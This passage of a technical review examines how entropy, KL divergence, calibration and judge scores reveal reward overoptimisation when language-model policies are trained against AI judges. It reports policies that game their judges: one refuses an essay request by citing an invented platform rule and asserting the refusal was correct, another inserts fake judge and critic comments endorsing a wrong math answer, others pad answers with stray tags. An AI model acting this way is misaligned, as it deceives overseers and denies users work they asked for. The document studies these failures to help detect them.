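| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

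Higher entropy correlated with solving more problems at least once on all five mathematics benchmarks, which makes sense if varied attempts cover more possibilities. The strongest correlation was between lower entropy and higher average accuracy in programming, which was not part of the training.

According to Aphale and Liu, Cui and colleagues argue that a model's initial entropy limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Revisiting Entropy* found that a policy can improve without using up its entropy. In one run, the researchers added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its initial level. Entropy then fluctuated around that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and surpassed the run without the bonus.

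Calibration worsened as entropy collapsed. Before training, the model gave correct answers a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. Ordinary GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. This effect was stronger with an entropy penalty and weaker with an entropy bonus. The policy's lack of confidence will therefore probably become a less reliable sign of a wrong answer as entropy falls, even when the reward is accurate.

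### Runs rewarded by a model

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, measured the loss of signal in runs with a language-model judge. The policy, a model of 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of made-up words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the original model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal, and the reward was the log-probability the judge gave the list. The policy never saw the animal's name. Kim and Choi then measured whether the policy's preferences had moved towards that animal, compared with a second run whose judge preferred another.

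The share of groups in which all eight lists got the same reward rose in all 46 of the study's combinations of policy, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. After 80 steps, the share was between 4% and 7% for one policy with prompted judges and made-up words, but between 57% and 86% for the other policy with fine-tuned judges and numbers. Entropy at step 40 correlated at 0.63 with the share of groups that still carried a signal at step 80. Entropy therefore has some value as an early warning that a run will stop learning.

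The share of groups that still carried a signal did not indicate whether the judge's hidden preference had reached the policy. The preference transferred detectably in 18 combinations, and in these the share at the end ranged from 14% to 96%. In the combination with 14%, half of the transfer had happened by step 24, but the share first dropped below 50% at step 36, so a developer would have noticed the collapse only after much of the unintended change had taken place.

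This result shows that a judge can pass on an unwanted trait while the answers lose little variety. It isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because lists of made-up words have no true quality to lose. A policy could presumably also exploit a judge without losing entropy. The earlier example with a fluent and a terse solution showed that entropy rises when the judge favours answers that were rare at the start, even if they are wrong. The looser limit and the entropy bonus tested in *Revisiting Entropy* might also keep entropy up with a flawed judge, but that paper's main experiments used accurate rewards.

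### Judges that prefer low-entropy answers

Falling entropy and a rising judge score can have the same cause, so they may not be separate pieces of evidence. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) sampled eight solutions to each GSM8K question from a 1.7-billion-parameter model and kept the 2,302 questions on which all eight were correct. They used a 30-billion-parameter judge to compare every pair of solutions to the same question, and calculated each solution's average token entropy under the model that wrote it. Within questions, the judge tended to rank lower-entropy solutions higher, with a Spearman's rho of 0.56 between its ranking and a ranking from lowest to highest entropy.

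Correctness can't explain this preference, because every solution was correct. Training a policy with such a judge would probably push it towards low-entropy solutions, even on problems it already solves every time. The judge's average score would rise and entropy would fall without any gain in accuracy on those problems.

Preferring low-entropy solutions may still be sensible. When Hiss and colleagues trained the model to favour low-entropy solutions over high-entropy ones, accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 67.8% to 71.2%. Training on the judge's preferences raised it to 75.5%, and random preferences left it at 67.7%. Low-entropy solutions may be ones the model can carry out reliably. The benefit did not extend to a version of the model already trained to follow instructions.

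Not every judge has this preference. When the small model judged its own solutions, its rankings correlated at −0.2 with the larger judge's. Learning from its own rankings reduced accuracy to 55.4% under one of the two training methods.

In Kim and Choi's runs, the connection between score and entropy is exact. Among valid lists, the average log-probability that the judge gives to the policy's text equals

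−KL(policy ‖ judge) − H(policy),

plus a constant if the judge's probabilities are rescaled to cover only those lists. Here KL(policy ‖ judge) is the KL divergence of the policy from the judge's own distribution over lists. If that divergence stays the same, the only way to raise the score is to lower the entropy. A developer who rewards text for being probable under another model should therefore expect entropy to fall by design.

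### Why a collapsed policy is hard to correct

Low result entropy indicates that the policy's answers would be hard to change through further training. Suppose a policy has learned to almost always answer 31 because the judge accepted it, and the developers then replace the judge with one that accepts only 41. The new judge can't reinforce 41 until the policy writes it.

| Probability of 41 | Result entropy (nats) | Average number of groups of eight until 41 first appears |
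|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 125 |

A training run may return to the same problem only a few times, so with 41 at 0.1%, training on this problem would probably never correct the policy's answer. Training on other problems could still make 41 more likely. If 41 then appears as the only accepted answer among eight, GRPO gives it a large advantage of 2.6.

Token entropy would stay high if the policy kept many ways of wording the solution that ends in 31, so it would not reveal the problem. Result entropy would be low, but it would be just as low for a policy that had settled on 41 and needed no correction. In practice, entropy helps developers decide when to act. If they suspect a judge, it is easier to replace it while the policy still writes some of the answers that a better judge would reward. If the policy has already collapsed, an earlier saved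 version may be a better starting point.

### KL divergence from the starting policy

Developers often plot the KL divergence beside entropy. The two are related by

KL = −H(p) − (average of log p_0 over the current policy's answers),

where p is the current policy and p_0 the starting one. If the starting policy is uniform, log p_0 is constant and the two curves contain the same information. Otherwise, KL also depends on how unusual the policy's current answers would have been at the start. The table shows the difference for the policy from the earlier example, which starts with 31 at 90% and 41 at 10%.

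| Current policy | Entropy (nats) | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 at 90%, 41 at 10% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 31 at 99%, 41 at 1% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 31 at 10%, 41 at 90% | 0.33 | 1.76 |
| 31 at 1%, 41 at 99% | 0.06 | 2.22 |

Entropy is again the same before and after the policy reverses its preference, but KL is large in the third row because the policy has moved to an answer that used to be rare. In the second row the policy has nearly lost the ability to write the correct answer, but KL has hardly changed.

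KL can therefore reveal when the policy moves to unfamiliar answers, where the agreement between judge and truth measured at the start may no longer hold. It is much less sensitive when the policy exploits an error that it already made often. A KL penalty has the same limitation. Aphale and Liu tried one on the version trained for 5.8 passes, and the highest pass@10 fell from 0.527 to 0.461, though they used only one penalty strength and one random seed. The penalty probably didn't help because it holds a policy near its starting point, which in this case already had low entropy.

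Neither measure depends on the truth, and policies that have learned quite different things can have a similar KL. In two of their combinations, Kim and Choi removed the part of the reward on which the two animal-loving judges disagreed. The preference no longer transferred to the policy, but the policy moved almost as far from its starting point as before, with a KL of 1.04 instead of 1.13 nats in one combination and 0.89 instead of 0.92 in the other.

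## The score the judge gives

Unlike entropy and KL divergence, judge-perceived quality depends on the judge as well as the policy. As derived earlier, a frozen judge's average score can hardly fall during training, so a rise alone is weak evidence of better answers. This average is distinct from three related quantities.

| Quantity | Definition | Truth labels required |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-perceived quality | Average score of the current answers | None |
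| Acceptance rate | Share of current answers that score above a threshold | None |
| Gap | Average score minus average true quality | A sample of current answers |
| Calibration | How closely each score matches the true quality of the answers that receive it | A sample of current answers at every score level |

### Acceptance rate, gap and calibration

The acceptance rate combines the policy's accuracy with both kinds of error the judge makes:

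acceptance rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate.

The judge from the confusion matrix accepts 66% of answers when 60% are correct. If its acceptance rate rises to 78%, accuracy may have risen to 80% with the same error rates, since 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78. Or accuracy may still be 60% while the false-positive rate has doubled to 60%, since 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.78. Wang's run in which acceptance rose from 66% to 78% was much closer to the second case.

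The gap distinguishes these two cases. It requires labels, and the judge's scores must be on the same scale as the truth. In the idealised model of training, subtracting the slope of true quality from the slope of the judge's score gives

d(gap)/db = Var(J) − Cov(q, J) = Cov(J − q, J).

The gap between the judge's score and true quality widens when the judge overrates high-scoring answers more than low-scoring ones. True quality starts to fall once this gap grows faster than the score.

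A judge is calibrated if its scores match the share of answers that are correct, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bands by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the share of correct answers in each band, and average these differences, weighting each band by its number of answers. The gap between a judge's average score and the overall accuracy can be zero even when the judge is badly calibrated. If half the answers score 0.9 and 70% of those are correct, while the other half score 0.3 and 50% are correct, the errors cancel in the gap but the ECE is 0.20. A judge that gave every answer the same score, equal to the overall accuracy, would have an ECE of zero, as *Calibrated Decision Rewards* points out, but GRPO would learn nothing from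 it.

In the idealised model, a judge that was perfectly calibrated on the starting policy's answers to each prompt would stay calibrated during training. Two answers with the same score gain or lose probability by the same factor, so the share of correct answers at each score never changes. The gap therefore stays at zero, and true quality rises as fast as the score.

A calibration figure measured before training guarantees much less, because a rare error can barely affect the ECE. In the 100-answer example, where the judge gives the worst answer the top score, the ECE is 0.01 at the start but grows to 0.095 at b = 10 and 0.63 at b = 100.

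Calibration figures also usually pool many prompts. Suppose answers scored 0.8 are always correct on an easy prompt and correct 60% of the time on a hard one. If both prompts supply equally many such answers, the judge looks perfectly calibrated at that score. But if developers train only on the hard prompt, the judge overrates those answers by 0.2.

### The origin of the two-curve picture

The standard picture of overoptimisation, with one curve for the judge's score and one for true quality, comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

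They then optimised a policy against each judge, either with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. They measured the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's average score to zero. The gold score R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

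The coefficient α describes the early gains, and β describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce them as d grows. Both depend on the judge and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results accurately up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

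The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β). The curve for reinforcement learning has the slope α − β − β log d, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

The peak's height is β times this d. For example, if α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, a KL divergence of 20 nats, and its height is 0.90. The table also includes a judge's score of 0.6d, because Gao and colleagues found that the judge's score eventually grew roughly linearly with d.

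| KL (nats) | d | Judge's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 2.69 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 8.00 | 4.80 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 7.31 | 0.00 |

The gold score stays within 10% of its peak from a KL of about 7 nats to about 44, while the judge's score rises from 1.6 to 4.0. A developer therefore has some leeway in when to stop, but can't tell from the judge's score when this plateau ends. The plateau's position also depends heavily on the judge. If β were 0.15 instead of 0.20, the gold score would peak at 106 nats instead of 20, and its peak value would be 1.55 instead of 0.90. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as judge size increased, while a single value of α fitted the reinforcement-learning runs for judges of all sizes.

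Gao and colleagues also looked for a formula for the judge's own score, which developers can see without labels, but didn't find a satisfactory one. Their laws instead describe the curve that developers can see only with labels.

Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimization, but barely changed the KL at which the gold score peaked or the gap between the judge's score and the gold score. A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier without improving the score reached at a given KL. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to early stopping, though they suspect this result depends on the training settings.

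Independent, normally distributed errors, like those in the earlier example, would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. They also warn that the laws may no longer hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the judge, though they thought their own policies were not that capable.

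The same rise and fall appears in training without a separate judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models with DPO and two related methods, which learn directly from preference pairs. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to the dataset's own. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form Gao used for best-of-n, fitted about as well, so the results support a rise and fall more strongly than they support the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

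### How much optimisation the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data used to train the judge. Aouad and colleagues supply one for the best result that can be reached. In their model, the true qualities of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the judge learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If the trained policy's KL divergence is at most K, its gain in average true quality is at most

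σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of N normally distributed values typically lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and the data contain no information about answers outside the comparisons. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), more optimisation can't raise the bound any further and risks exploiting the judge's errors.

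Adding data therefore helps slowly. With p = 1, the logarithm is 7.6 for a thousand comparisons and 14.5 for a million, so a thousand times as much data supports less than twice the KL divergence and raises the maximum gain by 38%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained judges on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach through best-of-n. For the smallest judge, a line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a line in log M explained 99.0% and a line in M only 57.1%. Slow growth is therefore well supported, but the square root is hard to confirm from this judge alone. With noise-free labels, the square root fitted the two larger judges' peaks better.

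Under this law, the KL at which to stop should depend on how much data the judge learned from, which changes how to use Gao's curves in practice. However, the tests mostly concern the height of the peak rather than its position, and none of them involves training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that suits best-of-n may stop reinforcement learning much too early.

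### The same score with opposite outcomes

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* how little the judge's score can reveal. Their gold judge, OpenAI's openly available reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output a score immediately. Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then were trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores.

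Liu and colleagues trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, without a KL penalty. They scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts with both the training judge and the gold judge. By the end, most policies trained with non-reasoning judges had reached the maximum training score of 9, and those trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges had come very close.

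Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended in severe reward hacking and its gold score fell, although larger judges delayed this and allowed a higher peak. With the two reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Both groups had training scores near 9, so those scores alone could not distinguish the outcomes.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge before training would not have helped much either. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect.

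| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 0.878 | Collapsed |
| The same, given written criteria for each prompt | 0.897 | Collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 0.859 | Rose |
| Reasoning, 8 billion | 0.893 | Rose |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 0.860 | Collapsed |

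Reasoning alone did not prevent the collapse. The gold score also declined with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, though less than with its non-reasoning counterpart. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on short reasoning (43 tokens on average instead of 982) also led to severe hacking.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers of a policy with a high gold score, they found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge as well. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that a platform rule forbade it to write text. It then added a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, a note that the refusal was correct, and an invented rule banning this kind of essay. The gold judge gave the answer 9 out of 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 answers they inspected.

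The gold judge's instructions were already designed to resist such tricks, and further changes aimed at this one did not work. The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares answers with those of a reference model in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. On the benchmark's creative-writing part, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, although another policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2%.

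The two policies had similar training scores, but the gold judge rated one a failure and the other a success. A user who wanted the essay would have considered both failures. A gap calculated from the gold scores would have looked small for the policy that refused to write, because the gold judge accepted the same refusals as the training judge. Gao and colleagues had expected this kind of manipulation to break their laws, and it limits every experiment that uses a stronger model as a substitute for the truth.

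### A gap that stayed flat

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* measured the gap with an answer key instead of a gold judge. Its judge has 26 billion parameters and outputs the probability that a solution's final answer is correct. The researchers averaged this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjusted it with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. They froze the judge before training the policy.

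A comparison judge used the same base model, prompt and adjustment procedure, but took its probability from the model's ordinary next-token output. Both judges trained the same starting policy for 100 steps on mathematics problems.

| Measured on the policy's own answers | Calibrated judge | Comparison judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gap during training | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
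| AUC | 0.956 | 0.943 |

Training with the calibrated judge raised held-out accuracy from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly matching the 76.9% reached with the answer key as the reward. Random rewards raised it only to 72.8%, so the improvement came from the judge's scores rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

These results show that a frozen judge's gap can stay flat while the policy improves, but not that calibration is the reason. The comparison judge, which had almost twice the ECE, also scored the policy too low throughout and showed no sign of being exploited. Its policy reached 75.5%, which is within the margin of error of the result for the calibrated judge's policy. The two-parameter adjustment also leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it can affect GRPO only through the spacing of the scores. The clearer benefit of calibration is that a developer could read the average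 score as a slightly low estimate of accuracy.

That reading failed on harder problems. In a second run, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed at the start, using a reward that added partial credit for promising attempts. The judge's average probability was 0.28 and true accuracy was 0.17, but the share of wrong answers the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout training. A positive gap can therefore come from the choice of problems rather than from exploitation, so a growing gap is a better warning sign than a large one.

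Calibration also varied by subject. Among programs the judge scored above 0.9 before adjustment, only 74% were correct. Refitting the two parameters on 100 labelled programs lowered the ECE for code from 0.142 to 0.090. The training results come from a single run per reward, on mathematics only, and the researchers work for the company that built the judge.

### What the shape of the curve can reveal

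The control has the same judge scores but a different truth, so no shape of the score curve can prove that the judge has diverged from the truth. Some shapes could still be more common in runs where the judge diverges than in runs where it doesn't.

A sudden jump is the most plausible candidate. Suppose that in the idealised model one kind of answer starts at 1 in 10,000 and scores 0.2 higher than all the others. Its share reaches 10% at b = 35 and 90% at b = 57. If it starts at 1 in a million, it reaches those shares at b = 58 and b = 80, so the score stays flat for longer and then rises just as quickly. A jump therefore suggests that a rare, high-scoring kind of answer has become common, but that answer could equally be a correct method the policy seldom used before.

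In at least one experiment, the judge's score did jump when the policy exploited it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to score solutions to GSM8K problems from 1 to 5. Although the judge could see the correct answer, its score rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early, and the policy began to add superfluous brackets and HTML tags. The size of the training gradient also increased when the hacking began. Developers can observe this without labels, but according to the paper it could mislead for some rewards. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gold score rose faster when the policies had probably found their refusal strategy, so a jump in a second judge's score isn't reassuring either.

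The absence of a jump is only weak evidence against overoptimisation, which can begin while the judge's score climbs steadily, as it did in Gao's runs. A developer also can't rely on the timing of an earlier run. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the step at which detectable hacking became dominant in coding tasks varied substantially even between repeated runs.

Saturation, where the score levels off near its maximum, is weaker evidence. A perfect judge's score levels off too, and in experiments by Liu and colleagues, the judge's score saturated whether the gold score rose or collapsed. Saturation is more suspicious when the score is implausibly high. If a small policy usually solves a quarter of a set of problems and the judge soon accepts nine-tenths of its answers, the judge is probably wrong, but we can only infer this if we know from another source what the policy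 can do.

How fast the judge's score rises may give some indication of how bad the hacking is. In two comparisons by Liu and colleagues, the judge whose score rose faster also led to worse hacking. One compared judges with short and medium-length reasoning, and the other compared a non-reasoning and a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters. But each comparison involved different judges, and a wider spread of scores also makes the score rise faster.

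The policy can still be changing when the score curve is flat near the maximum, because GRPO's rescaling can give answers scoring 8.98 and 8.99 very different advantages.

When the judge scores each criterion separately, a rise on only some of them can be a reason to look more closely. Suppose a judge rates essays for accuracy, clarity and thoroughness, and all three averages start at 0.60. If accuracy stays at 0.60 while the other two rise to 0.90, the overall score reaches 0.80. The policy may have learned to write confident, well-organised essays with the same number of factual errors. It may also have improved everything it could, if getting more facts right would require knowledge it doesn't have.

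The argument for this check is mostly theoretical. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and describes hacking as optimisation that increases the bias instead of the quality. Separate curves could expose a bias that affected only a few criteria, but the paper describes the biases as deeply entangled, and a trick like falsely claiming that a refusal was correct could raise the score on every criterion at once.

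Answer length is an easier feature to track, since judges often favour longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the change in answer probabilities for weaker models than for stronger ones, which suggests that weaker models rely more on such simple features. But growing length is an unreliable sign of exploitation. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy's average answer grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens with the calibrated judge, and to 1,049 tokens when the answer key supplied the reward.

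## The measures side by side in training runs where the truth was known

In three sets of training runs, researchers recorded the truth alongside the judge's score, so it is possible to check which measures moved, in which direction and how early. Sarr used a toy system with no language. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, and Wang trained much smaller models on grade-school problems. Only Sarr plotted rank correlation, entropy and judge-assigned score for the whole run.

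### Exact curves in a toy world

The policy and the judge in Sarr's system are both GRUs, a small type of recurrent neural network. Sarr ran the training five times with different random seeds and, after every round, calculated the policy's average true quality, its entropy, the Spearman correlation between judge and truth, and the judge's average score. The first three are exact, with no sampling noise, because a program can go through all 4,096 possible strings.

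In most runs, true quality jumped in the first round to about the same local optimum and then hardly moved. One run got stuck at a much lower quality. The correlation fell fastest at the beginning, around the time quality jumped, and stayed well below its starting value. Entropy soon collapsed, while the judge's score kept climbing.

An alarm based on the falling correlation would therefore have gone off at about the time of the policy's only real improvement. It would have been correct about the judge, but a developer who stopped training in response could have lost some of that gain. Entropy would have given a late warning, because when the policy became nearly deterministic, in the third round, true quality had already stalled for about two rounds.

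Most of the rise in the judge's score after the third round must have come from the judge giving higher scores to strings that the policy was already writing. As derived earlier, a frozen judge's average score rises at a rate limited by the variance of its scores across the policy's answers. That variance is close to zero when the policy is nearly deterministic, because it writes almost the same string every time. With a co-trained judge, a rising score at near-zero entropy is therefore a sign that the judge is changing. This check requires no labels, but it doesn't show whether the new scores are less accurate than the old ones.

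### Changing how the judge learns

Sarr then tried several ways of stabilising the system. The table shows where each one ended, on average.

| Variant | True quality | Correlation between judge and truth |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Average score of several judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge periodically reset towards its original state | 1.770 | 0.718 |
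| Judge updated once per 10 policy updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, plus corrections from a small labelled set | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Judge continuously corrected with the true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

The last variant uses the truth throughout training, so it isn't a practical method, but it shows that much better policies exist in this world than the baseline finds.

For the other variants, Sarr reports the best of several settings: updating the judge once every 2, 5 or 10 policy updates, averaging 3 or 5 judges, and resetting the judge every 3 or 5 rounds. For the corrections, Sarr tried labelled sets of 5% and 10% and intervals of 1, 10 and 200 policy updates. Picking the best setting favours the variants over the baseline, which had only one setting. An average over a few runs is also sensitive to a single bad run. According to Sarr, averaging several judges mainly prevented the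 one bad outcome seen in the baseline and did not make good runs better.

The final correlation predicts the final quality poorly. Across the seven rows, Spearman's rho between the two columns is 0.58, and it drops to 0.32 without the variant that uses the truth throughout. The frozen judge and the periodically reset judge ended with the same correlation, but the policies trained against them differed in quality by 0.16.

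One reason is that the correlation gives every string equal weight, while a collapsed policy writes only a few of them. Measuring the correlation on-policy would not help much here, because a policy that always writes the same string leaves nothing to correlate. Another reason is that the final correlation doesn't show what the judge rewarded in the first round, when most of the learning happened.

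Entropy doesn't reliably distinguish the better variants from the worse ones either. The policies trained with a frozen judge kept more entropy than the baseline policies but were hardly any better. With slower judge updates, entropy stayed above zero for much longer and quality improved. Sarr concludes that a policy should have time to explore before the judge adapts to it. That is plausible, but slower updates changed both the judge's accuracy and the policy's entropy, so we can't tell from this comparison which change improved quality.

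Sarr's work, published on a personal blog, covers one artificial quality function, one world size and one type of network. It illustrates how the measures can move relative to one another, but it isn't evidence about language models.

### A frozen judge weaker than the policy

Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model than the policy, as a frozen judge. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems, a level the policy soon passed. The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share of verdicts that accepted it. The judge received only the policy's solution, not the private reasoning that preceded it.

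They compared this with a form of debate in which the policy also plays a critic. The critic argues that the solution is wrong, the judge reads both texts, and the critic's reward is 1 minus the solver's. In a separate run, the reward came from the answer key.

| Source of reward | Number of runs | Peak held-out accuracy | MCC of the judge | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 3 | 72.6% | Fell steadily | Declined |
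| Judge with debate | 4 | 74.7% | Stable for much longer | Stayed near the peak |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Not applicable | Levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.87% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

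The judge's reward rose with and without debate, though more slowly with it. The MCC fell much sooner in the runs where accuracy later declined, so only the MCC clearly separated those runs from the rest.

A change in the share of correct answers can also lower the MCC, but it can't explain much of this fall. For the judge in the earlier confusion matrix, a rise in that share from 67% to 73% would lower the MCC only from 0.62 to 0.61. The steady decline must be mostly due to the judge making more errors on the policy's new answers.

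Two details make the MCC look somewhat better as an alarm than it would be in practice. The published curves average over a window centred on each step, so every point includes later steps that a developer watching the run wouldn't have seen yet. The debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, so some of their stability could come from slower training.

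### Whether the level or the rate of decline matters

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. They also added a longer debate in which the solver answers the critic. The MCC was most stable with the longer debate, less stable with the ordinary debate and least stable without debate. Held-out accuracy followed the same order.

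In the longer debate, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's in ordinary debate but declined at a similar rate, and the resulting policy was nearly as accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that whether a policy stays accurate may depend more on how fast the MCC falls than on its level, although a low level slows learning.

This fits the earlier analysis of GRPO with a yes/no grader, in which moderate, constant error rates only slow learning down. A falling MCC means the error rates on the policy's answers are getting worse. Comparing the MCC with its starting value would therefore make more sense than setting a fixed threshold such as 0.5. However, the evidence is a comparison of two sets of curves that came from different judges and different debates.

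The judge's score can also fall while a policy exploits the judge. In early debate experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer texts and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The solver receives whatever reward the critic doesn't win, so its reward must have been low. Kenton and colleagues add in their blog post that accuracy collapsed in these experiments. A developer who watched only for a rise in the solver's score would have missed the problem. The MCC reflects errors in both directions, which is one reason Kenton and colleagues chose it.

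A rising score can also come entirely from real improvement at first. When the researchers instructed the policy to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower than that of a policy without the instruction but reached a similar peak, because solving the problems was an easier way to win the judge's approval. With the weakened judge and no debate, it then began to exploit the judge, but more slowly than the uninstructed policy. Kenton and colleagues think it spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction.

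### What the judge's replies and the solutions revealed

Kenton and colleagues don't report the policy's entropy, so we can't tell whether it collapsed in these runs. The researchers did find other signs that don't require labels.

Without debate, the judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial, often repeating the policy's steps without checking them. The judge was frozen, so its typical reply could get shorter only if the policy had learned to write something different. But with the weakened judge, replies shortened in every form of training, including the longer debate, where accuracy held up best. Clearer solutions could also be quicker to assess. Shorter replies are therefore a reason to read some of the answers, but they don't show exploitation by themselves.

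In this case, reading the solutions would have quickly shown that the judge had diverged from the truth. The policy had learned to include comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

In one example problem, a secretary receives letters 1 to 9 in order, each placed on top of the pile, and types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. The policy's solution assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. That leaves only the choice of which of letters 1 to 7 remain, so its answer was 2⁷ = 128.

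But letter 9 may have been typed before lunch, or it may arrive at any time in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be missing from it, which gives k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up over all 128 subsets of the seven letters gives 704. The policy's solution instead continued with invented remarks in which the critic and the judge agreed that the logic was sound, and the judge accepted the solution. A reader could find those remarks suspicious without knowing the correct answer.

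In machine learning, a large gap between results on training problems and on new ones is the usual sign of overfitting, but checking for it here would have been falsely reassuring. Kenton and colleagues found that the gap was much larger when the answer key supplied the reward than when the judge did, and the contrast grew when they used only a fifth of the training problems. Their explanation is that a trick for fooling the judge works on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. So if the judge's score also rises on new problems, that may only mean that the trick generalises.

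### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang trained two policies against frozen judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, with two to four runs for each of the 12 pairings. For every pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of the starting policy's correct answers. Wang then tracked the false-positive rate with a measure called the fooled fraction:

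fooled fraction = (current false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate).

This measure is 0 at the start and reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. In the pairing that produced the solution ending in 31, the false-positive rate rose from 22% to 54%, which gives 0.32/0.78 = 0.41. Subtracting the initial rate makes it easier to compare judges that were lenient from the start with judges that became lenient later.

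In the table, onset is the step at which the fooled fraction first reaches 0.3 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The fooled fraction listed is the average over steps 101 to 150. The last two columns show how the policy's greedy answers to 200 held-out problems changed between the start and step 150.

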